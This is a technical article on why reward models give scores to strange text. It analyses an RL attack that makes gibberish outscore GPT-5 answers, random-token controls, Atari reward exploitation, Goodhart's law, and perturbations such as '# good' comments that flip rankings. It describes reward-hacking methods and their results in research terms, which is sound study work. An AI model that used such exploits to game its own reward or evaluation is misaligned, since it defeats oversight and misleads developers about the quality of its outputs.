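# Off-distribution inputs as a control: telling reward-model blind spots from the arbitrary scores of strange text

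## Reward models, unfamiliar inputs and four explanations of a high score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots because a network can grade far more responses than people have time to read. But the score is only a prediction, and a search for high-scoring text sometimes produces text that nobody would want. For instance, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to write gibberish that leading reward models score above answers from GPT-5.

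A search like that may uncover a specific fault in the reward model. Or the model may give more or less arbitrary scores to any text that looks nothing like its training data, so that a long enough search was bound to find a high one. A high score alone fits both explanations. Telling them apart takes controls, and judging those controls requires knowing where the scores come from.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To write, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard training recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then train a reward model on human preferences, typically collected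 by showing a person two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. The standard design has no way to abstain, so it scores any string of tokens, including a page of random characters, the same way it scores an essay.

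### What the comparisons pin down

The usual training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the response that the person chose, y₂ for the one they rejected, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The probability that a person prefers y₁ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

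The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

The scores enter this formula only as a difference. Add some amount c(x), which may depend on the prompt but not on the response, to every score for that prompt:

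[ r(x, y₁) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + c(x) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to both scores in a comparison does not change the loss, which depends only on their difference. A reward model that gives two responses 3 and 1 therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that gives them 103 and 101. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. More data does not determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated score converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

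So a score of +30 means nothing on its own. Zero does not separate good responses from bad ones, and a response that scores +30 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores +10 on another. Researchers can choose where zero falls, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* when they shifted each of their reward models so that the starting policy's responses averaged 0. (The loss does not constrain the constant added to each prompt's scores, though in practice the constants probably don't vary without limit, because one network scores every prompt.) The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is informative, so experiments on odd responses need a good reference answer to the same prompt, whose score the odd response has to beat.

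Even the size of a gap between scores needs careful interpretation. In the Bradley–Terry model the gap is a log-odds, so it should reflect how often people would agree on the choice. Gao and colleagues generated their training labels by machine and always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the difference. The labels therefore contained no information about confidence, and the researchers had to rescale their reward models afterwards.

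### Text that appears in no comparison

Comparing responses within a prompt removes the free constant but leaves a larger gap in what training determines. The loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so it has no term for a response that appears in none of them. If the reward model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each response, the entry for an unseen response could hold any value without changing the loss.

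A reward model uses the same weights to score every response, so each training pair also changes the scores of text outside the training data. This works well for responses that resemble the training examples, which is why reward models are useful. For text that resembles none of them, the score is a by-product of adjustments made for other reasons.

The pairs cover very few of the possible responses. Gao and colleagues used a large set of 100,000 comparisons, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different hundred-token responses. The two responses in a pair are also similar, because both came from the same policy. The reward model learns to tell a good answer from a slightly worse one, and its training data may never include a pair that compares a good answer with noise. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes systematic failures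 on novel responses to this limited coverage. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes more generally that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution. An input unlike the training data is off-distribution, which the papers mostly call "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

This argument implies that nothing forces a reward model to score strange text sensibly. It doesn't imply that the score will be high, since a reward model that gave all gibberish the lowest scores would also fit the argument. Experiments are needed to find out which way a given model errs.

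### How far a policy moves, and Goodhart's law

Training a policy against a reward model tends to carry it toward unfamiliar text. Researchers track the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy P and the original model Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

with the sum over all responses y. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that the trained policy always gives one fixed response, which the original model would have written with probability q. The sum collapses to −log q. A response that the original model writes one time in a thousand costs 6.9 nats, and a string of gibberish with probability e^−500 costs 500.

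Most training runs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. As Lambert explains, this penalty grows large when the new policy puts much of its probability on text that is unlikely under the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or too many special characters.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one, stays fairly close to the starting policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for a thousand draws and about 10 for sixty thousand. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n does, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across different search methods. KL also measures distance from the starting policy, not from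 the reward model's training data, though the two are roughly the same when the training pairs came from that policy.

The resulting problem is known in economics as Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration with learned rewards in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained reward models on comparisons between clips of play, each under two seconds long. In most of the experiments, a program supplied the preferences based on the real game score. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents from scratch against them.

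In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents trained with frozen reward models did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning during training. Leike and colleagues reproduce the plot, which shows the frozen model's predicted reward rising through training while the true score collapses. The same reward models had already guided one agent to play well. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen models. When feedback continued, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as the agent began to rely on it, and the reward model learned from the correction.

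The Atari agents were clearly practising reward exploitation, which means getting high scores through the reward model's errors instead of through better behaviour. The two curves don't show which kind of error they exploited, because two different kinds would produce the same plot. Each frozen model might have learned a wrong criterion for good play that another reward model trained on the same clips would also have learned. Or it might have assigned an arbitrary high score to some part of the game that the earlier agent never visited.

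### Four explanations

When a reward model gives an odd response a high score, at least four things could be going on.

**Blanket inflation.** The model scores nearly all unfamiliar text highly. The search then deserves no credit, because almost any strange string would have done.

**Erratic scoring.** Scores on unfamiliar text vary widely without a pattern. Most are unremarkable but a few are very high, so a long search finds a high score that is peculiar to that model. A simple calculation from Gao and colleagues shows how selecting for high scores also selects for error. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses selected for high scores, the expected share of the apparent gain that is real is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), which is half when the two variances are equal.

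In that model, harder selection still improves responses on average, but by less than the score indicates. Gao and colleagues instead saw true quality rise and then fall, so the errors must have been worse than well-behaved noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the tail is long, pushing the measure higher can damage the goal. This matters for gibberish because its scores may have a long tail even if a small sample shows no extreme values.

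**The reward model has learned a wrong rule** that it applies across prompts and that other reward models may share. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then get a high score by rambling. Only this explanation describes a blind spot in the strict sense, a reproducible kind of bad response that the reward model scores above good ones.

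A strange response may score high because it is good. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's match at the board game Go, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in the program's favour. Any test for exploitation has to allow for answers that are unusual but right.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Random text | Similar text on other prompts | Other reward models | Human readers |
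| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket inflation | High scores without any search | High | High only if they share the bias | Bad |
| Erratic scoring | Mostly unremarkable, with rare high scores | Mostly unremarkable until a new search | Mostly unremarkable | Bad |
| A wrong rule | Low, unless the text happens to fit the rule | High | High where they learned the same rule | Bad |
| A good response | Low | High where it answers the prompt | High | Good |

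Scores on random text can confirm or rule out only blanket inflation, because the other three explanations in the table all allow low scores there. Human readers can judge whether a response is actually good. They can do this quickly for gibberish, but an unusual proof or a strange piece of code may take longer. Erratic scoring is hard to distinguish from a wrong rule, and the evidence for that has to come from the table's two middle columns.

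Neither of those columns separates the explanations cleanly. A reward model might react mainly to the response and hardly at all to the prompt, and then a single stray peak would carry over to every prompt and look like a rule. A real rule might also belong to only one model, so failure on other models does not refute it. The difference between a stray peak and a rule is also partly a matter of degree, because a pattern may cover only three strings, which is hardly a rule, or a whole family of texts, which is too many for an accident. More than one explanation can be true at once, since a model could score all strange text a little too high and also have a wrong rule.

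### "Off-distribution" and "adversarial" are not opposites

A high-scoring text can be both adversarial and off-distribution, though discussions of such results often treat these as alternatives. "Off-distribution" describes how a text relates to the reward model's training data, while "adversarial" means that someone found the text by searching for something that would fool the model. The output of an attack is usually both. Bukharin and colleagues define adversarial examples as responses that score highly on the target model while being off-distribution and of low quality.

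The theory of Goodhart's law has the same overlap. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, two of which matter here. In the extremal form, selecting for the measure leads into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger as optimising so hard that one leaves the realm of typical outputs. In the adversarial form, an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure causes the breakdown. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the forms often occur together, and that an adversarial agent can do its damage by creating extremal effects.

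Gao and colleagues use the adversarial label more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they doubted that their own models could do this. They class a reward model's off-distribution failures as extremal. In their terms, a gibberish string that ordinary training happens to produce is an extremal failure, but the same string with the same score could also be called adversarial if a researcher found it while trying to break the reward model. Zhang and colleagues argue that their gibberish is not a trivial out-of-distribution effect. That claim makes sense if it means that the reward model doesn't inflate the scores of all unfamiliar text, but the gibberish is still off-distribution.

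## The random-token baseline

Zhang and colleagues use a random-token baseline to argue that the attack's high scores are not a trivial out-of-distribution effect. They drew tokens at random, without searching for high scores, and ran the resulting text through the same reward models. If unfamiliarity alone earned high scores, the random text should have earned them too. It scored far below good answers, which rules out that explanation but leaves several other questions about the attack open.

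### An attack that writes gibberish

*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* first appeared in April 2026. Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning to fool reward models, but their attacking models wrote ordinary language. To search outside language, Zhang and colleagues put a scrambling step between the policy and the reward model.

Every token in a vocabulary has a number, its token ID. The policy writes an ordinary response, and the scrambling step swaps each token for another according to a fixed table, which turns a sensible paragraph into a jumble of unrelated fragments. The reward model scores the jumble as a response to the original prompt. The researchers tried two tables. One replaces each token with the token that has the same ID in a different model's vocabulary. The other is a random shuffle of a single vocabulary, made once before training starts.

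Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy using only the reward model's score for the jumble, without the usual KL penalty. The researchers trained the policy on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and tested it on 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, which include factual questions and creative writing. The policy wrote eight responses to each test prompt.

The targets were two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. The text that scored high consists of repetitive fragments, with words from several languages, pieces of code and tokens that the tokenizer reserves for special purposes. It is clearly not a good answer, so its quality can't explain the high scores.

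### How the control works

For the baseline, Zhang and colleagues generated sequences of 2,048 token IDs, the maximum length of the attack's responses, drawing each ID uniformly at random. They decoded each sequence into text, paired it with one of the 100 test prompts, and recorded the reward model's score. They used eight sequences per prompt, or 800 for each reward model, and did not use the scores to choose which sequences to average.

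GPT-5's answer to each prompt was the reference answer. The beat rate is the share of individual sequences that scored above the reference answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama model: mean score | Llama model: beat rate | Qwen model: mean score | Qwen model: beat rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
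| Attack using another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack using a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100.0% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the random scores as strongly negative, but only their distance from the reference answers' scores is informative, not their sign. Random text scored 20.9 points below GPT-5 on the Llama model and 16.1 points below on the Qwen model. Taken at face value in the Bradley–Terry model, a 16-point gap means odds of about nine million to one in favour of the reference answer.

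The attacks produced gaps of similar size in the wrong direction. On the Llama model, gibberish from the shuffled vocabulary scored 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers. Random tokens scored below those answers by a smaller margin. The gaps on the Qwen model were smaller, at 8.7 and 6.7 points.

The Qwen model's 1.0% beat rate for random text is eight sequences out of 800. Each prompt had eight sequences, so a single prompt with a badly scored reference answer could account for all of them. The 1.0% rate is far below the attack's beat rates.

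### What low scores on random text rule out

The control is aimed at blanket inflation. To state exactly what that explanation predicts, write y* for the reference answer to prompt x and u for a sequence drawn uniformly at random. Define

p(x) = P( r(x, u) > r(x, y*) ).

Uniform sampling gives every sequence of 2,048 tokens the same probability, so before decoding p(x) is simply the fraction of all such sequences that beat the reference answer. Blanket inflation predicts a fraction near 1. The observed fractions were 0 out of 800 and 8 out of 800. For these two reward models, then, being off-distribution is not enough to earn a high score. (How small the true fraction might be is a matter of sample size.)

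Random tokens have a practical advantage because a researcher can be confident that they contain no good answers. Collections of supposedly unfamiliar material are less dependable. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers use to test whether a classifier notices unfamiliar inputs. In one popular collection, 59.5% of the images showed an object from a category that the classifier had been trained to recognise, so the test would have penalised the classifier for identifying the object correctly. Similarly, a set of "strange" responses assembled from web pages could include some reasonable answers.

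### What they leave open

Zhang and colleagues' experiment involves two factors, namely whether the text is familiar and whether anyone searched for a high score. Arranging the Llama model's results by these factors leaves a hole:

| | No search | Search for high scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar text | GPT-5 answers: +17.48 | Not in this comparison |
| Unfamiliar text | Random tokens: −3.42 | Attacks: +33.64 and +43.78 |

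In the bottom row, trained gibberish scores 37 to 47 points above random gibberish, so the search mattered. Unfamiliarity may have mattered too. A search may be able to reach +40 only with off-distribution inputs, even though most of them score badly. Testing this would require running an equally long search over readable responses and seeing how high the scores went. The readable attack by Bukharin and colleagues doesn't provide that test because it had a different objective, which was to find responses on which several reward models disagreed.

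The baseline also can't separate erratic scoring from a wrong rule. Imagine a reward model that has learned a definite but absurd rule, which adds 40 points to any response containing one particular run of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that 2,048 random draws contain that run is about

2,046 / 100,000³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²,

or two in a trillion. The rule would apply to every prompt, and 800 random sequences would show no trace of it.

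A second imaginary reward model has no such rule. It generally gives strange text low scores, but one string in a million happens to get +40 for no reason that extends to other strings. The chance of finding such a string in 800 draws is less than one in a thousand. Both models would produce the same clean baseline, and a long enough search could find high scores in both, even though only the first has a blind spot.

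A further limitation is that uniformly sampled sequences are all the same kind of text, though they differ in every detail. A sequence of 2,048 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains only about 21 matching pairs, so it has almost no repetition. The scores were correspondingly close together. On the Llama model, the lowest of the eight scores for a prompt averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33.

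Long repetitive passages are such a tiny fraction of all possible sequences that uniform sampling will never produce one. The same is true of English prose. The statement "nearly all sequences score low" is therefore compatible with "nearly all repetitive sequences score high", and repetitive text is what the attack produced. The baseline refutes inflation across all possible sequences but can't exclude it within some narrower family of strange text. (The scrambled text of the untrained attacker scored low too, which is some evidence against the simplest version of that idea.)

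### The phrase "trivial out-of-distribution effect"

Zhang and colleagues' control supports their claim for both reward models, but only if the claim keeps the word "trivial". A summary of the paper could easily shorten the phrase to "not an out-of-distribution effect". The experiment doesn't support that version, because it never varied how familiar the text was while holding the search fixed.

They attribute the high scores to "adversarial token patterns discovered through RL optimization". The claim that the patterns were "discovered through RL optimization" is well supported, since the trained policy's text scored high and random text didn't. But "patterns" suggests that the reward model responds to some recurring feature wherever it appears, and a low average score for random tokens isn't evidence of that.

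Other parts of the experiment do give the word some support. The policy trained on one set of prompts and succeeded on another, so it had not simply memorised a separate high-scoring string for each prompt. This is evidence against the most extreme version of erratic scoring, in which every prompt has its own unrelated peaks. It is weaker evidence against a peak that depends only on the response, because a reward model that mostly ignored the prompt would give the same string a high score for every prompt.

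Both scrambling tables also led to high scores on both reward models. High-scoring gibberish must therefore be common enough for searches from different starting points to reach it. To tell whether the searches found the same weakness, one would have to alter the successful texts piece by piece and see which changes lower the score. Zhang and colleagues began this by cutting responses short, which lowered the scores.

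### Token IDs or decoded text

The two versions of the paper describe the control differently. In the first, the researchers sampled the 2,048 token IDs from the attack policy's vocabulary and fed them directly to the reward model. In the current version, they decoded the random sequences before scoring them. Both versions report the same figures.

The difference matters because decoding a token sequence and tokenizing the text again may not give back the original sequence. Suppose two neighbouring random tokens are "th" and "e". They decode to "the", which a tokenizer would normally encode as one token. Some tokens contain only part of a character and turn into a replacement symbol when decoded alone. Feeding IDs directly to the model can therefore give it sequences that no written text would produce. The model might score such a sequence low because of its impossible tokenization, in which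 case the score would be little evidence of how the model treats strange text.

A control should also differ from the attack only in the thing under test, which here is the search. The current version decodes the attack's output, places it in the reward model's standard conversation format and tokenizes it again. If the random IDs had skipped these steps, the difference in processing could have caused part of the gap in scores.

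The choice of vocabulary raises a similar problem. When the policy and the reward model have different tokenizers, some of the policy's token IDs may exceed the largest ID in the reward model's vocabulary. In the attack, Zhang and colleagues replaced all such IDs with the last valid one. If they had sampled random IDs from the policy's vocabulary and applied the same replacement, that token would have appeared too often for the sequences to be uniform draws from the reward model's vocabulary.

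Two different procedures would be unlikely to yield the same averages to two decimal places, so the researchers probably corrected only the description, not the experiment. The gap between random text and the attacks is also probably too large for the route to explain. But a researcher repeating the control on another reward model should decode the tokens and report which vocabulary they came from.

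### When the control comes out the other way

The random baseline could have failed, as it once did in image recognition. An image classifier divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of categories, and researchers often call the largest share its confidence. A standard classifier has no "none of these" category, so, like a reward model, it has to produce an answer for any input, even a meaningless one.

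*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary search to find meaningless images that classifiers label with high confidence. The search changed images at random and kept the changes that raised the classifier's confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable images that a handwritten-digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. The search appeared to be uncovering hidden faults in the network.

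In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested classifiers on random noise, an example of what they call "rubbish class examples", inputs that belong to no category. They generated 10,000 images by drawing every pixel independently from a normal distribution, ran digit classifiers on them, and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 50%. One neural network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, failed on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

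Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary search was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The small classifiers gave inflated scores to nearly any meaningless image, so finding one by search revealed little about that particular image.

They traced the problem to the networks' largely linear behaviour. A linear function keeps rising or falling at the same rate, so its outputs become more extreme as the input moves away from the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points, made no errors on the noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved a version of this for a common family of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number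 brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It doesn't cover text either, because tokens come from a finite list and can't be scaled up.

High confidence on noise can be misleading unless it is compared with confidence on real inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured an average confidence of 77% on noise for a CIFAR-10 classifier. But given one real image and one noise image, the classifier had higher confidence on the real one about 97% of the time. For a reward model, reference answers play the role of the real images.

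In an ImageNet test reported in *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), Inception-v4, a classifier with 1,000 categories, was given 100 random noise images. The leading category, "kite", received an average probability of only 8.4%. Searching for images that produced high confidence was also harder on ImageNet. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved individual pixels for 20,000 generations against an ImageNet classifier, the median confidence across categories reached only 21.59%, although confidence exceeded 99% in 45 categories. With a search that favoured regular patterns such as symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The result of a noise control on one model is therefore a poor guide to the result on another, and a search confined to noise-like images may miss high-confidence images that a search over patterned ones finds.

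A classifier that passes the noise test can still fail on other unfamiliar images. The same Inception-v4 model assigned seven of eleven paintings to categories such as "ant", "coil" and "spider web" with more than 50% probability. Conversely, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many systems designed to detect unfamiliar images did poorly on simple synthetic ones, most noticeably the systems that did well on natural photographs.

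Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also shows that a clean baseline is a poor guide to what a search will find. When the network classified noise as an object, the label was "frog" about half the time and never "truck", so the noise baseline for "truck" was perfect. Yet one small adjustment to the noise, in the direction that raised the probability of "truck", made the network classify it as a truck every time. For "airplane", which the network also never assigned to plain noise, one such adjustment worked 24.7% of the time.

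A developer can even train a model to pass this test. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, but one such adjustment could still fool it. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, then searched near those images and found high confidence again. That confidence fell substantially only when they searched for the nearby image with the highest confidence during training and trained the network on that image too.

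## How reward models score strange text that nobody optimised

Zhang and colleagues measured low scores on uniformly random tokens, but those results may not carry over to other kinds of strange text, such as a good answer with every tenth word replaced, a stray fragment of code, or an English sentence spelled with Cyrillic letters. Researchers have scored several such texts without searching for high rewards, and the results vary with the kind of text and the reward model. Most of these studies didn't measure whether the strange text outscores a good answer, which matters most for judging an attack.

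### Corrupting text word by word

An early example is *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested one reward model, based on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model than those behind current reward models. They used pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. They corrupted each word in the prompts, the responses or both with a set probability, by deleting it, replacing it with a random word or inserting a random word. They repeated each test with ten sets of random corruptions. At a rate of 75%, a sentence about a troubled relationship began "titian am looking forward hearing spherule thoughts waxflower".

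They measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scored higher, and confidence, the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the higher-scoring response. To compute calibration error, they grouped the pairs by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

Accuracy fell as the corruption increased. When responses were lightly corrupted, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they were heavily corrupted, confidence dropped sharply too, and the model was better calibrated than on clean text. The better calibration is not very impressive, because a model that is right half the time with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Low confidence means only that the two corrupted responses got similar scores.

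LeVine and colleagues plotted these results without listing the numbers, but they gave figures for a second test, in which they translated the text into French, Spanish and German:

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

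Translation had about the same effect as corrupting 15% of the words. In both tests, strange prompts did less damage than strange responses, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This reward model's scores seem to depend mainly on the response, so an attack's success across prompts would be weak evidence that the model had learned a wrong rule.

The study can't show whether nonsense outscores a good answer, because accuracy compares two responses that have undergone the same treatment. Suppose a clean summary scores 5 and two heavily corrupted ones score 12.1 and 12.0. The model is inflating the scores of nonsense. If the corrupted ones had scored −12.0 and −12.1 instead, it would be penalising nonsense, yet accuracy and confidence would come out exactly the same. (LeVine and colleagues also warn that the human label may not mean much once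 both summaries are nonsense.)

### A detector that trusts high scores

LeVine and colleagues' method for detecting off-distribution inputs gives some indirect evidence about the level of the scores. It takes the scores r₀ and r₁ of the two responses in a pair and computes

energy = −log( e^r₀ + e^r₁ ).

A higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. The formula comes from image classification, where a classifier's outputs tend to be larger for images that resemble its training data.

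The detector assigned higher energy to a pair with translated responses than to an ordinary pair 72.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 63.1% when only the prompt was translated and 77.1% when both the prompt and responses were. The detector isn't accurate enough to filter inputs. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 71% of the other when only the responses were translated.

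Energy is high when both scores are low, so the detector's partial success implies that this one model tended to score translated responses below English ones. The detector also worked better as word corruption increased, which suggests that the model scored heavily corrupted text lower still.

The same formula makes the detector useless against a successful attack. A gibberish response with a score of +40 has very low energy, so the detector would classify it as highly familiar. To catch such text, a developer needs a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on the reward model's score.

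### Small changes with large effects

More recent reward models react very differently to different corruptions. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the prompts and responses of RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used to choose a target. They designed the transformations by hand, without consulting any model's scores, so that the better response should remain better. They tested seven reward models that output a score and three language models that read both responses and pick one.

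The table gives accuracy before and after some of the transformations for three of the scoring models:

| Transformation | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | GRM, Llama 3 8B | InternLM2 20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% → 92% | 92% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| One letter missing from 30% of words | 91% → 88% | 90% → 84% | 88% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 90% → 51% | 88% → 53% |
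| Prompt in a simple letter cipher, with an explanation of the cipher | 91% → 66% | 92% → 28% | 92% → 68% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 88% | 96% → 94% |
| "# bad" after each line of the correct program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 32% | 96% → 56% |

How strange a text looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it affects a reward model's rankings. A wall of quotation marks is obvious to readers but barely affected the rankings. Replacing a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic "е" may go unnoticed, yet such substitutions brought the rankings close to chance, because the tokenizer converts the altered words into quite different tokens.

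The cipher results limit what can be concluded from the 2023 study, in which random prompts did little harm. Encoding only the prompt cut the GRM model's accuracy to 28%, and a rarer version of the cipher cut it to 19%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the cipher made the model usually score the worse response higher. The two studies used different tasks as well as different models, and a summary may be easier to judge without its prompt than an answer to a question is. Each reward model needs to be checked to see whether it mostly ignores the prompt.

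The programs with "# good" and "# bad" comments are the closest thing in the benchmark to a blind spot. Comments don't change what a program does, but these lowered accuracy for all ten models, and to below 50% for eight of them. Unfamiliarity can't be the main cause, since adding "# bad" to both programs lowered accuracy much less. The models apparently treat the comments as information about quality. Wu and colleagues found this wrong rule by guessing it, without any search.

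Most of these tests, like LeVine and colleagues' work, transform both responses, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the scores went up or down. Wu and colleagues looked at the scores separately and found that some transformations changed them drastically with little effect on the ranking. A baseline that records only how often the model picks the better of two strange responses would miss such changes.

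### Comparing strange text with the clean original

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made the comparison that the pair tests leave out. They scored good responses to 100 prompts before and after inserting unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages, and repeated this with many different sentences for each response. On a reward model they trained from Llama 3.2 3B, the insertion raised the score only 2.33% of the time.

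This is direct evidence that one mild kind of strangeness doesn't generally inflate reward-model scores. The result doesn't hold for every model that scores text. The same kind of insertion raised the score 21.1% of the time on a reranker and 31.2% of the time on a retriever, two kinds of model that search engines use to judge how relevant a passage is to a query. Tamber and colleagues also tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, the series that Zhang and colleagues attacked, and found that inserted sentences raised the score more often on larger models.

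The researchers searched for edits that would raise the scores of bad responses. They made simple changes such as swapping letters or repeating words, scored up to 256 candidates at each step and kept the best ones. Within 512 steps, 93.3% of the bad responses outscored the good response to the same prompt. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.33% for inserted sentences, because an inserted sentence counted as a success if it raised a good response's score by any amount, while an edited response had to outscore a better one. Isolating the effect of the search would require making the same number of letter and word edits at random and counting how often the result outscored the good response.

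Nonsense that nobody optimised sometimes scores as well as good text. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a candidate reward for humour that included a test for surprise, based on the distance between numerical representations of sentences. Of 50 replies with their words in random order, 13 passed the test, compared with 12 of 50 witty replies. This was not a reward model trained on human preferences, and a test designed to reward distance can be expected to reward nonsense. Still, the result illustrates why the kind of strange text matters, because a random-token baseline would contain nothing like a shuffled sentence.

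### Every possible one-token answer

The studies above sample from a much larger set of texts. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided sampling by restricting responses to a single token. They gave ten open reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, code, emoji and control tokens.

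The table shows the distribution of scores for six of them, over the tokens their vocabularies share. Skewness measures asymmetry, and a positive value means the longer tail is on the high side.

| Reward model | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | −18.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
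| QRM, Llama 3.1 8B | +16.6 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | −6.8 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| GRM, Gemma 2 2B | −5.3 | 1.4 | 1.46 |

The means can't be compared across models because raw scores have no fixed zero. Even the means for the two versions of one Skywork model differ by 21 points.

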